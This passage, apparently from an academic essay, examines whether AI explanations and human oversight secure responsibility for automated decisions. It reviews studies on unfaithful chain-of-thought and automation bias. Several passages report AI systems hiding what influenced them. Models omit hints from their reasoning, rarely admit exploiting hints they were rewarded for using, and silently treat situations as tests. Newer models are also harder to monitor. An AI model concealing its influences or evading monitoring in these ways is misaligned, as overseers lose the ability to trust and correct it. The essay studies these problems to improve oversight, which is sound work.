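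Where people look also makes a large difference. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning with the final answer in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the result:

| Where the hint appears | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read both the reasoning and the answers would have found some mention of the hint in 88% of cases, compared with about a third for someone who read only the answers. The study searched for keywords, however, and a response can mention a hint without indicating that the model followed it. Still, an employer who wants Herbert to know what he is doing should give him the full reasoning where the supplier makes it available, not just the final paragraph.

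A model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. Cornish and Rogers, whose work Young discusses, gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that its reasoning acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Finding that a model reports one kind of influence is therefore poor evidence that it reports another. Chen and colleagues also found that models rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

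Baker and colleagues still defend reading a model's reasoning, arguing that it can help people notice dangerous behaviour without being a perfect record of how the model works. A safety team may catch a plan to cheat if some of it appears in writing. But Herbert needs to know whether one specific fact lowered April's ranking, and a mostly informative text may leave that out. Instead of relying on the model's account, he can change the postcode and ask again. Since a language model may answer the same question differently each time, he would have to repeat this often enough to tell a real effect from chance.

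### Reading a model's internal activity

If a model's own account is unreliable, researchers can try to look inside the model. As a language model processes text, it represents its current state as long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers mean.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, turn activations into ordinary sentences. They train two copies of a model together. One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other rebuilds the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the more information the description must contain. The rebuilt activations scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect.

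The descriptions have revealed things that models did not write. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they indicated that the model was treating some situations as tests without saying so. An early version of the model also answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated English prompts with untranslated replies. The researchers also edited a description to check that it captured something that affects behaviour. The model was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", so they changed the references to rabbits to mice, rebuilt the activation from the edited description and fed the difference back into the model. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time.

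But these descriptions are also post-hoc explanations, and training does not directly reward them for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they often get the theme right and the details wrong. For a passage about a royal dynasty, for example, a description might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words are more likely to be true, and the researchers confirmed their main findings by other methods. A developer looking for a possible bias can treat each description as a lead and check it in these ways. Herbert could not safely use one to decide whether April's postcode or her college had counted against her, because that is the kind of detail the descriptions often get wrong.

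Such tools are improving quickly. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey reported in *Circuits Updates* an improved "lens" for reading the concepts a model represents midway through its processing. The new lens identified the intermediate steps a model used in its reasoning better than earlier versions did, though the two researchers asked readers to treat the result like preliminary work shared at a lab meeting.

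Two interpretability teams have meanwhile adopted less ambitious goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues (December 2025), explained that Google DeepMind's team had turned from fully reverse-engineering models to practical problems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand neural networks completely by describing their parts and how they interact. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months. Some of its tools already support monitors that Anthropic runs on its models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

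One reason for the change directly affects written explanations. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, the text Herbert can read will cover less of what produced the advice, and he will depend more on tools that only specialists can use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their tools for several open models, so an employer with the right staff could try them, but customers who rent a closed model have to rely on its maker.

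### What a false explanation does to the decision-maker

Suppose one recommendation in ten rests on something improper, such as a postcode, and the written reasons reveal this a third of the time, roughly as often as the answers in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* mentioned the hint. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 100 are improper, and about 67 of those come with reasons that look clean, as do all 900 proper ones. When Herbert reads clean reasons, the chance that the recommendation is improper therefore falls from 10% to about 7% (67 out of 967). If he could read the full reasoning, and it revealed the problem 88% of the time, finding nothing improper there would lower the chance to about 1%.

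An explanation that is often unfaithful still gives Herbert a little information, provided he knows how little. But he may take it at face value. Without an explanation, he would know that he does not know why the system ranked April last, and he might rerun her application with a different postcode. If he reads a fluent paragraph about her lack of leadership experience and thinks he has his answer, he skips the test and is worse off than if he had received no explanation. Experiments on users are needed to find out how often people react this way.

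A false explanation can also excuse Herbert. Someone who follows advice he cannot assess knows he is taking a risk, so he may be like the hunter who fires into a bush. But if Herbert has read a specific and plausible reason from a source he had grounds to trust, he has evidence that he is *not* discriminating. He is less able to know what he is doing, and harder to fault for not knowing. An explanation that his company introduced to secure a responsible human in the loop would then have widened the responsibility gap. Blame might instead fall on a supplier who knew the explanations were unreliable, or on an employer who never tested them. If either had warned Herbert that the reasons often omit the deciding factor, he would again be knowingly taking a risk.

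April is also harmed when Herbert sincerely passes the false reason on to her. Because he appears to have answered her, she may spend months gathering proof of her leadership experience and never ask about her postcode. Even if everyone at the company believed the false reason, it would not be the kind of account that the Court of Justice said Dun & Bradstreet owed CK after a mobile phone operator refused her a contract.

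## Whether explanations help people catch wrong advice

Even a faithful explanation helps April only if Herbert uses it well. If explanations support responsibility by improving what decision-makers know, people who receive them should accept good advice and reject bad advice more often than people who don't. Many experiments have tested this, with mixed and often disappointing results.

### How experiments measure reliance

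Overreliance means accepting AI advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these behaviors from trust, which is an attitude. For example, a busy manager may follow a system he distrusts because it saves him time. One common cause of overreliance is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them.

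The simplest measure of overreliance is the share of wrong recommendations that people accept. This measure can mislead, because someone who ignores the system and guesses on a yes-or-no question will still agree with about half of its mistakes. Many researchers therefore ask people for an answer before showing them the advice. They then count how often people switch from a wrong answer to the system's right one, and how often people keep a right answer when the system's is wrong.

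When the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the weight a person gives to the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the system's estimate is 60%, and she settles on 50%. The weight is 10/20, or 0.5. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it completely.

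Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether explanations help people catch mistakes. Suppose Herbert judges 60% of applicants correctly and the system judges 80% correctly. If persuasive explanations lead him to accept every recommendation, his accuracy will rise to 80%, though he won't have caught any of the system's errors. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found this weakness in earlier studies that seemed to show explanations helping. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with an AI system's recommendations and explanations, but the system alone reached 87%.

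### Explanations that persuade

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from the US law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw the system's recommendation and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the exam answer.

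On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the system 84%. People who saw its recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the words behind the recommendation highlighted were right 88% of the time. The explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether or not it was right, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Explanations written by a person did no better than automatic ones. On the book reviews, though, highlighting did improve accuracy by about 5% when the system was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, which may have made them warier of the system.

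The participants were online workers with little at stake, but clinicians have had similar trouble. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%. They then saw predictions from an ordinary model and from one that the researchers had deliberately biased, and a random half also saw image-based explanations. Their accuracy changed by the following numbers of percentage points:

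| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The harm from the biased model was about two points smaller with explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with a further loss of up to 2.7 points or a gain of up to 7.2, so explanations may have helped somewhat, but even the largest plausible gain would not have offset all of the harm.

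According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations shown to clinicians highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. They faithfully revealed the AI's fault, which unfaithful explanations would have hidden, but the clinicians still did much worse than they had without AI.

Explanations may also add little when the advice is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI system's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced those predictions. The second increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

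Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference to either result.

### When checking is cheap

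Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offer a reason for these failures in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. People weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of getting the answer right, and in many experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone guessing the calories in a photographed meal gains little from an estimate for each ingredient, because she then has to guess whether each estimate is right.

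They tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to choose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance. In the largest mazes, it reduced overreliance because following a line was much easier than searching for a way out. A list of directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but was tedious to follow, and it worked no better than no explanation. When the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned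 them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

The maze explanations let people check the answer itself, which most explanations of AI advice do not. A route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right. A heat map on an X-ray shows which areas influenced a model's diagnosis, but the diagnosis can be wrong even if those are the right areas. Herbert can check a figure for April's experience against her application in seconds, but he has no similar way to check an explanation that she seems unlikely to stay long.

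The effort needed to check advice affects whether people catch errors, even without explanations. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted errors in some. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column. They caught 31% of the errors that they could recognise only by understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure.

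Some participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall. People who viewed AI favourably missed more errors than sceptics did. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, perhaps because the bonus was small and uncertain, or because trying harder doesn't help someone who has misunderstood the rules.

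If people do weigh the effort of checking against its benefits in this way, they will be more tempted to skip checks as systems become more accurate. Someone who checks 100 recommendations can expect to find up to 20 errors if the system is wrong a fifth of the time, but at most one if it is wrong once in 100 cases. Skipping the check is often more reasonable in the second case, though the remaining error may be just as serious for the person it affects.

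### Advice from language models

Language models can make wrong advice harder to recognise. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the models state invented facts in the same fluent, confident prose as true ones, often with citations and other signs of expertise. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that physicians studied by Umerenkov and colleagues became more likely to agree with a diagnosis when they saw an explanation, though the explanations contained significant errors.

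Citations should make advice easier to check, since readers can compare it with the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a system that looks up medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions unaided. After answering each question, they saw the system's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

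Physicians were much readier to accept an answer when they thought at least one source supported it:

| Starting position | A source seemed to support the system | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right | 93 of 121 switched to the right answer (77%) | 17 of 50 switched (34%) |
| Physician right, system wrong | 8 of 23 kept the right answer (35%) | 23 of 25 kept it (92%) |

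Citations seem to have had the same double effect as the explanations that Bansal and colleagues tested. The evidence for citations is weaker, because the researchers did not randomly assign supportive citations and some groups were small. A physician who already found an answer convincing may also have been quicker to see support for it.

But it was reasonable for physicians to give way to a supported answer. In the first column of the table, the system was right in 121 of 144 disagreements (84%), while the physicians ended up right in 101 (70%), so they would have done better by always switching to its answer. Even in the second column, always switching would have made them right 67% of the time instead of 53%. This habit still leads to some overreliance, because a physician who follows well-supported advice will sometimes abandon a right answer, and a patient could suffer each time.

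Training does not seem to remove the problem. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Consulting the advice was optional, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The group without planted errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Bad advice probably caused only part of this gap, since the second group also lost the benefit of good advice in three cases. A third group with no AI help would have separated the two effects.

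The largest recent review found somewhat better results for explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, gathering 1,955 results from 420 papers. As in 2024, people with AI did better than people alone (by 0.53 standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (by 0.35). This time, the gain over people working alone was larger when the AI explained itself.

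That is encouraging, but the analysis was exploratory, and experiments with explanations may differ from the others in ways that also affect performance. The analysis also does not show whether the explanations helped people judge the advice or just persuaded them to follow a system that was usually right, since either would make them perform better than people working alone.

### Whether experts are harder to mislead

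Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, suspect that unrealistic experiments exaggerate automation bias. In many of the studies that found it, paid online workers judged matters they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Others tested experts on tasks that were not part of their work. In the four studies that found no automation bias, experts did tasks like those in their jobs. Three other studies of this kind did find the bias, but the evidence was much weaker.

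This makes sense, because an online worker who earns more by finishing quickly has little reason to check anything. Experts can also check advice with less effort, and they know more about what to look for. In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate, the system 73% and the two together 90%. When people used a system of the same accuracy to detect fake hotel reviews, a task on which they were only 55% accurate alone, the two together reached 69%, which was worse than the system alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, which would make human review least effective on the tasks where people most need advice.

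However, expertise does not fully protect people from wrong advice. It still affected Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians and the physicians in Pakistan, even though diagnosis is part of their job. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeat the task with AI advice at least two weeks later. In about 7% of cases, experts replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one after receiving wrong advice. Some of these changes might have happened without the advice, since people's estimates vary from day to day. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it moved the final estimates further from the truth. More experienced experts relied less on the system.

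Even these studies used written cases or stored images, so a mistake could not have harmed a patient. Real stakes might make doctors more careful. But doctors at work have many other demands on their attention, and the participants may have guessed that the researchers were testing them.

People need to accept correct advice as well as resist wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public on an identification task. Cadets gave up their first answer for wrong AI advice, which the study counted as automation bias, in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% among the public. But both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, and the cadets' training did not seem to make them more willing to accept correct advice.

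People adjust their reliance on a system to its record, though perhaps too little. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* by Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), 577 people watched a diagram-drawing tool fail in 10%, 30% or 50% of its attempts. They then bid for the chance to use it themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Someone who expected the same success rate and cared only about the average payoff would bid up to about 45, 35 or 25 cents. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have had good reason to expect more failures. But their bids fell by much less than the tool's value did. Telling Herbert how often a system errs may therefore be less useful than defenders of tested reliability hope.

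### Deciding before seeing the advice

If people don't engage with explanations on their own initiative, an employer can try to make them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick acceptance of advice. One makes people commit to an answer before they see the advice, and another makes them wait for it. These methods reduced overreliance more than showing explanations alone did.

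These methods also had drawbacks. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that participants also accepted correct advice less often. People performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so an employer that chooses software by asking staff what they prefer may choose the wrong version. The methods most helped people who enjoy demanding mental work, who may already have been the most likely to think for themselves.

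Deciding first gives Herbert something to compare with the advice. If he has written down that April is in his top three because of her experience, a low ranking will prompt him to ask why the system's assessment differs from his. Without a view of his own, he may read her application looking for reasons to agree. Ziadeh and Knoche report several studies in which people made more accurate decisions, and relied on AI more appropriately, after forming their own opinion.

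The order in which the physician and the AI give their opinions may matter less for some language models. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed patients better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Answering first also doesn't guarantee that people will keep their answer. Chanda and colleagues' physicians all recorded an answer before seeing the system's, but 15 of the 23 who were right gave theirs up when a wrong answer seemed to have a source.

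Another approach is to tell people which advice to check. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a green, amber or red light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half.

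A red light makes checking worthwhile by directing a physician's limited attention to the cases where a mistake is most likely, though it does not explain the advice. It also gives her a new system to rely on. If all the models share a mistake, the light will be green, and she will have even less reason to check the advice. A similar signal in hiring could direct Herbert to doubtful rankings, but it would be as hard to test as the rankings themselves.

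### Missing a visible warning

Baum and colleagues require only that a decision-maker be in a position to know what she is doing. A clinician who saw that the model had relied on bone density seems to meet this requirement, because she could have worked out that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia. If she missed the problem, the explanation made her easier to blame without making her patient safer.

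Whether she deserves that blame depends on what others could reasonably expect of her. Suppose two clinicians accept the same wrong diagnosis, one because she ignored the highlighted image and wanted to go home, the other because she studied it carefully and took the highlighting for a sign of disease. An experiment would count them together, but under FitzPatrick's test for culpable ignorance, the first is much more clearly at fault.

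Experiments can help set the standard for judging people who miss wrong advice. If trained clinicians with enough time usually miss a clue, it is unfair to blame one of them just for missing it, though they could all be careless in the same way. Skipping a quick, familiar check is harder to excuse. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. Any lawyer knows how to look up a case, and doing so would have exposed the mistake.

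This also limits the argument that blame makes people careful. Blame gives Herbert a stronger reason to check, as the 50-cent reward did for people solving mazes. It can prevent errors he would find with more effort, such as a wrong figure for April's experience, but it does little about errors he would not recognise even after looking. And if he has 300 applications to review by the evening, he may not have time to check, which is a problem of control.

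When people predictably miss certain errors, responsibility for those errors shifts towards whoever set up the review. A hospital that knows of these experiments can foresee that some clinicians will overlook a highlighted fault, so it cannot treat the explanation as a safeguard just because the necessary information was on the screen. Before relying on the explanation, the hospital could plant known errors in practice cases and count how many its staff catch with and without the explanation.

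## Whether understanding is enough without control

Suppose Herbert receives a faithful explanation of every ranking and knows how to read it. He has 300 applications to review in an eight-hour day, or 96 seconds for each. To reject a ranking, he must write a report and get his director's approval, which she has never given. When an explanation shows him that the system marked April down for her postcode, he knows that following its advice would mean penalising her for where she lives. He meets the knowledge condition, but it is doubtful that he meets the control condition.

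Having no alternative doesn't always excuse people. If Herbert shares the system's prejudice and gladly signs the rejection, he is to blame, like Frankfurt's Jones, who acted for his own reasons though he couldn't have done otherwise. If he instead objects, writes the report and is overruled, the rejection is mainly his director's doing because Herbert couldn't prevent it, though he may still have a duty to tell April or a regulator what he learned from the explanation.

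### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments used it to demand that people, not computers, remain in control of lethal force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned the demand into a theory. They argue that being in the loop is not enough, since an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is also in the loop. They extend Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control, which concerns a single person's mind, to whole systems of people and machines. From this they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

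Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that matter to those reasons, so that it would behave differently if either were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier was responding to the snow, so its answers were right until someone showed it a husky in the snow.

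The reasons can belong to designers, managers or lawmakers as well as to Herbert, and they can be bad ones. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war has control of it, and is to blame for what it does. Likewise, if Herbert's director wants to keep out people from April's neighbourhood and the system does so, it tracks the director's reasons. If nobody at the company wants this, the system is tracking a postcode when it should be tracking ability, and it fails the condition however well Herbert understands the system.

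Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Explanations of AI advice help people understand the system, but they don't help a clerk who can read a credit score well but thinks the computer makes the decision.

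The same person must meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility, but they have had too little training and overestimate the weapon. Together, the two groups understand everything that matters, but there is still a responsibility gap. Explaining the weapon's limits to the commanders would close the gap.

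Tracing can also lead back to an earlier moment. A pilot should check before take-off, or have others check, that the aircraft's automatic systems will let him do his duty in an emergency. If he skips the check and later finds himself locked in, he may be responsible for a collision he can no longer avoid. By the same reasoning, Herbert should object to his 96 seconds before the first application arrives. Designers should make such checks possible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing jobs, training and institutions, as well as the technology, for meaningful human control.

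### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask a more practical question, which is when a person supervising an AI system can actually reduce its risks. They propose four conditions, and Herbert could fail any of them:

| Condition | What the overseer needs | How Herbert could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An available action that makes a relevant difference | His director refuses every override |
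| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation and of what would help | He has no time to read the explanation |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it through | He is exhausted after 200 files |
| Fitting intentions | The will to reduce the risk | His bonus depends on speed |

Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, but that effective oversight also requires fitting intentions. A racist supervising university admissions might override the system whenever it ranks a person of colour highly. He would be fully responsible for what he does, and his oversight would be worse than none. So an oversight arrangement can give April someone to blame and still fail to protect her.

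They also list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight. Making a system more understandable contributes only to epistemic access, whereas training can contribute to all four conditions. Time pressure damages epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power, as when an overseer has a fraction of a second to press a button. Some safeguards can backfire. If Herbert must justify each override in writing, he may let a ranking stand because he can't put his doubts about it into words.

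Sterz and colleagues distinguish real options from "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button. An option can be real even if it is unattractive, such as a costly shutdown of a whole production line. Herbert's right to ask for an override is a pseudo-option if his director refuses without reading his reports.

Taken strictly, their definition of responsibility excuses too much. Vasquez, the backup driver, was looking at her phone and did not know someone was crossing the road, so she lacked epistemic access then. But she was responsible because she could have kept watching. The definition must therefore allow for indirect responsibility, as tracing does.

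Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which will apply to the first high-risk systems in December 2027, covers much of the same ground. It requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
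- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Three of the five abilities concern what overseers know and two concern what they can do. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That requirement would count against Herbert's director. Neither list limits how many cases a person may have to review in a day. Sterz and colleagues criticise Article 14 for mixing concrete demands, such as a stop button, with vague ones, and for ignoring the system's inputs. An overseer who interprets a score correctly may still miss that someone typed in the wrong figure.

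### Whether oversight rules protect bad systems

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such policies can do harm. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assume that people can correct algorithms. Green finds that most of the evidence contradicts this, so giving people the power to override a system does not ensure that they will use it well. American judges, for example, often override risk scores that recommend release, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

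Green's second objection is that a rule requiring oversight makes a flawed system look safe to adopt. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, because judges kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, finding that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning defeats itself, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and courts have no reason to use one that isn't allowed to change any.

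Oversight also gives institutions someone to blame. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent Black man, the police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed the investigation. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies that sold the technology were more responsible for the arrest than the officers, who had become what Elish would call a moral crumple zone.

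Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is more mixed, and that people should not give up on oversight before working out what makes it effective. Green's own article cites a child-welfare office in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Better design can also help. In one method, the system gives a person a short list of answers to choose from, with a guaranteed probability that the list contains the right one. This has made final decisions more accurate on some tasks.

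There is also a legal reply to Green. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, observe that a clerk who rubber-stamps every output might keep a decision outside the GDPR's Article 22, but would not satisfy the AI Act, which requires effective human oversight. This answers Green only if regulators can tell effective oversight from a rubber stamp. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, consider turning the AI Act's Article 14 into a checklist, but note that the possible items are endless and could even include the maximum length of an overseer's shift. Herbert's employer could tick "can override the output" without mentioning that no override has ever succeeded.

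Green would keep human oversight, but a government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show by experiment that its staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. Sterz and colleagues could accept the experiments, since their four conditions suggest what to test. They disagree more deeply with Green about systems that he considers unjust however well they work, such as police facial recognition. Better oversight would make those systems harder to oppose, and improving an overseer's knowledge or power does not show that anyone should use them.

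### Feeling responsible with fewer options

If people have too little time or knowledge to choose well, a designer may want to remove the dangerous options. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects an overseer's sense of responsibility. The 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery drone flying by itself. Near the end of each video, the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather, a failing propeller or an obstacle. Ten seconds later, six actions appeared on the screen, including flying higher and landing immediately, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one.

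Depending on their group, participants could select all six actions, four, two or only one, and a simulated AI system greyed out the rest. For the first nine flights, the action that would save the drone was always available. On the tenth, the drone crashed whatever the participant did. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

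People with a single option felt less responsible for the crash than people in each of the other groups. They also had a weaker sense of having caused it, and felt less able to foresee or understand it. Faas and colleagues found no significant difference in felt responsibility among the groups with two, four and six options. The restriction improved safety only when it left people nothing to decide. Accuracy over the first nine flights was higher with one option than with two, four or six, and did not differ significantly among the other three groups.

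Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups. The paper's abstract reports no change in the AI system's rated responsibility, but its results show a difference between people with one option and people with six.

An earlier report on the same experiment, *Give Me a Choice* (2024), adds that people with one option felt less autonomous and that this difference grew over the ten flights. They also found the work less meaningful than people with two or six options did. In a real job, an overseer who thinks her work is pointless may stop paying attention. People with one option could still refuse to act, but refusing could not save the drone. Across all groups, participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions.

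Faas and colleagues conclude that designers may remove bad options as long as they leave a meaningful choice, and they warn against offering fake choices. But the final flight in their experiment shows how well fake choices might work. Nobody could have prevented the crash on that flight, so a participant with six options had no more control over it than a participant with one. She still felt more responsible, probably because some of the options looked plausible and her choices had mattered on earlier flights. The experiment measured how responsible participants felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. An employer could make Herbert feel responsible by giving him several buttons that all lead to the same rejection.

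The experiment also varied choice but not explanation, so it can't show whether explaining the greyed-out options would have made people with one option feel more responsible, or whether explanations would have helped the others choose better. It does suggest that control affects how much people think they know, since participants with one option felt they understood the crash less even though all four groups watched the same videos.

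### Agents that never stop for a decision

So far, Herbert has always had a chance to say no. With AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps toward a goal with little supervision, there may be no such chance. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "secretary agent" that handles email for the head of a research group. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules and declines meetings, and passes on whatever needs her attention, dealing with dozens of items an hour. If she approved each one, she would lose the time she hoped to save. If she only checked overall patterns occasionally, she might find out about a serious harm too late.

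Their proposal moves most of her control to before and after the agent acts. Beforehand, she writes a "normative agenda" that sets out what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values and commitments it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must stop and ask her. It might have to ask when it is very uncertain, the situation is new, the stakes are high, or its actions start to drift in one direction. Afterwards, she inspects what it did, revises the agenda and starts again.

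This is a way to achieve tracking over a long series of actions. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had already distinguished reasons close to an action from more distant ones. A self-driving car may brake and merge perfectly while ignoring its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the secretary agent may have a good reason for each meeting it declines. But students tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already taken the free slots, so over a week students may receive most of the refusals. The head of the group cares about supervising them and would not have approved this pattern.

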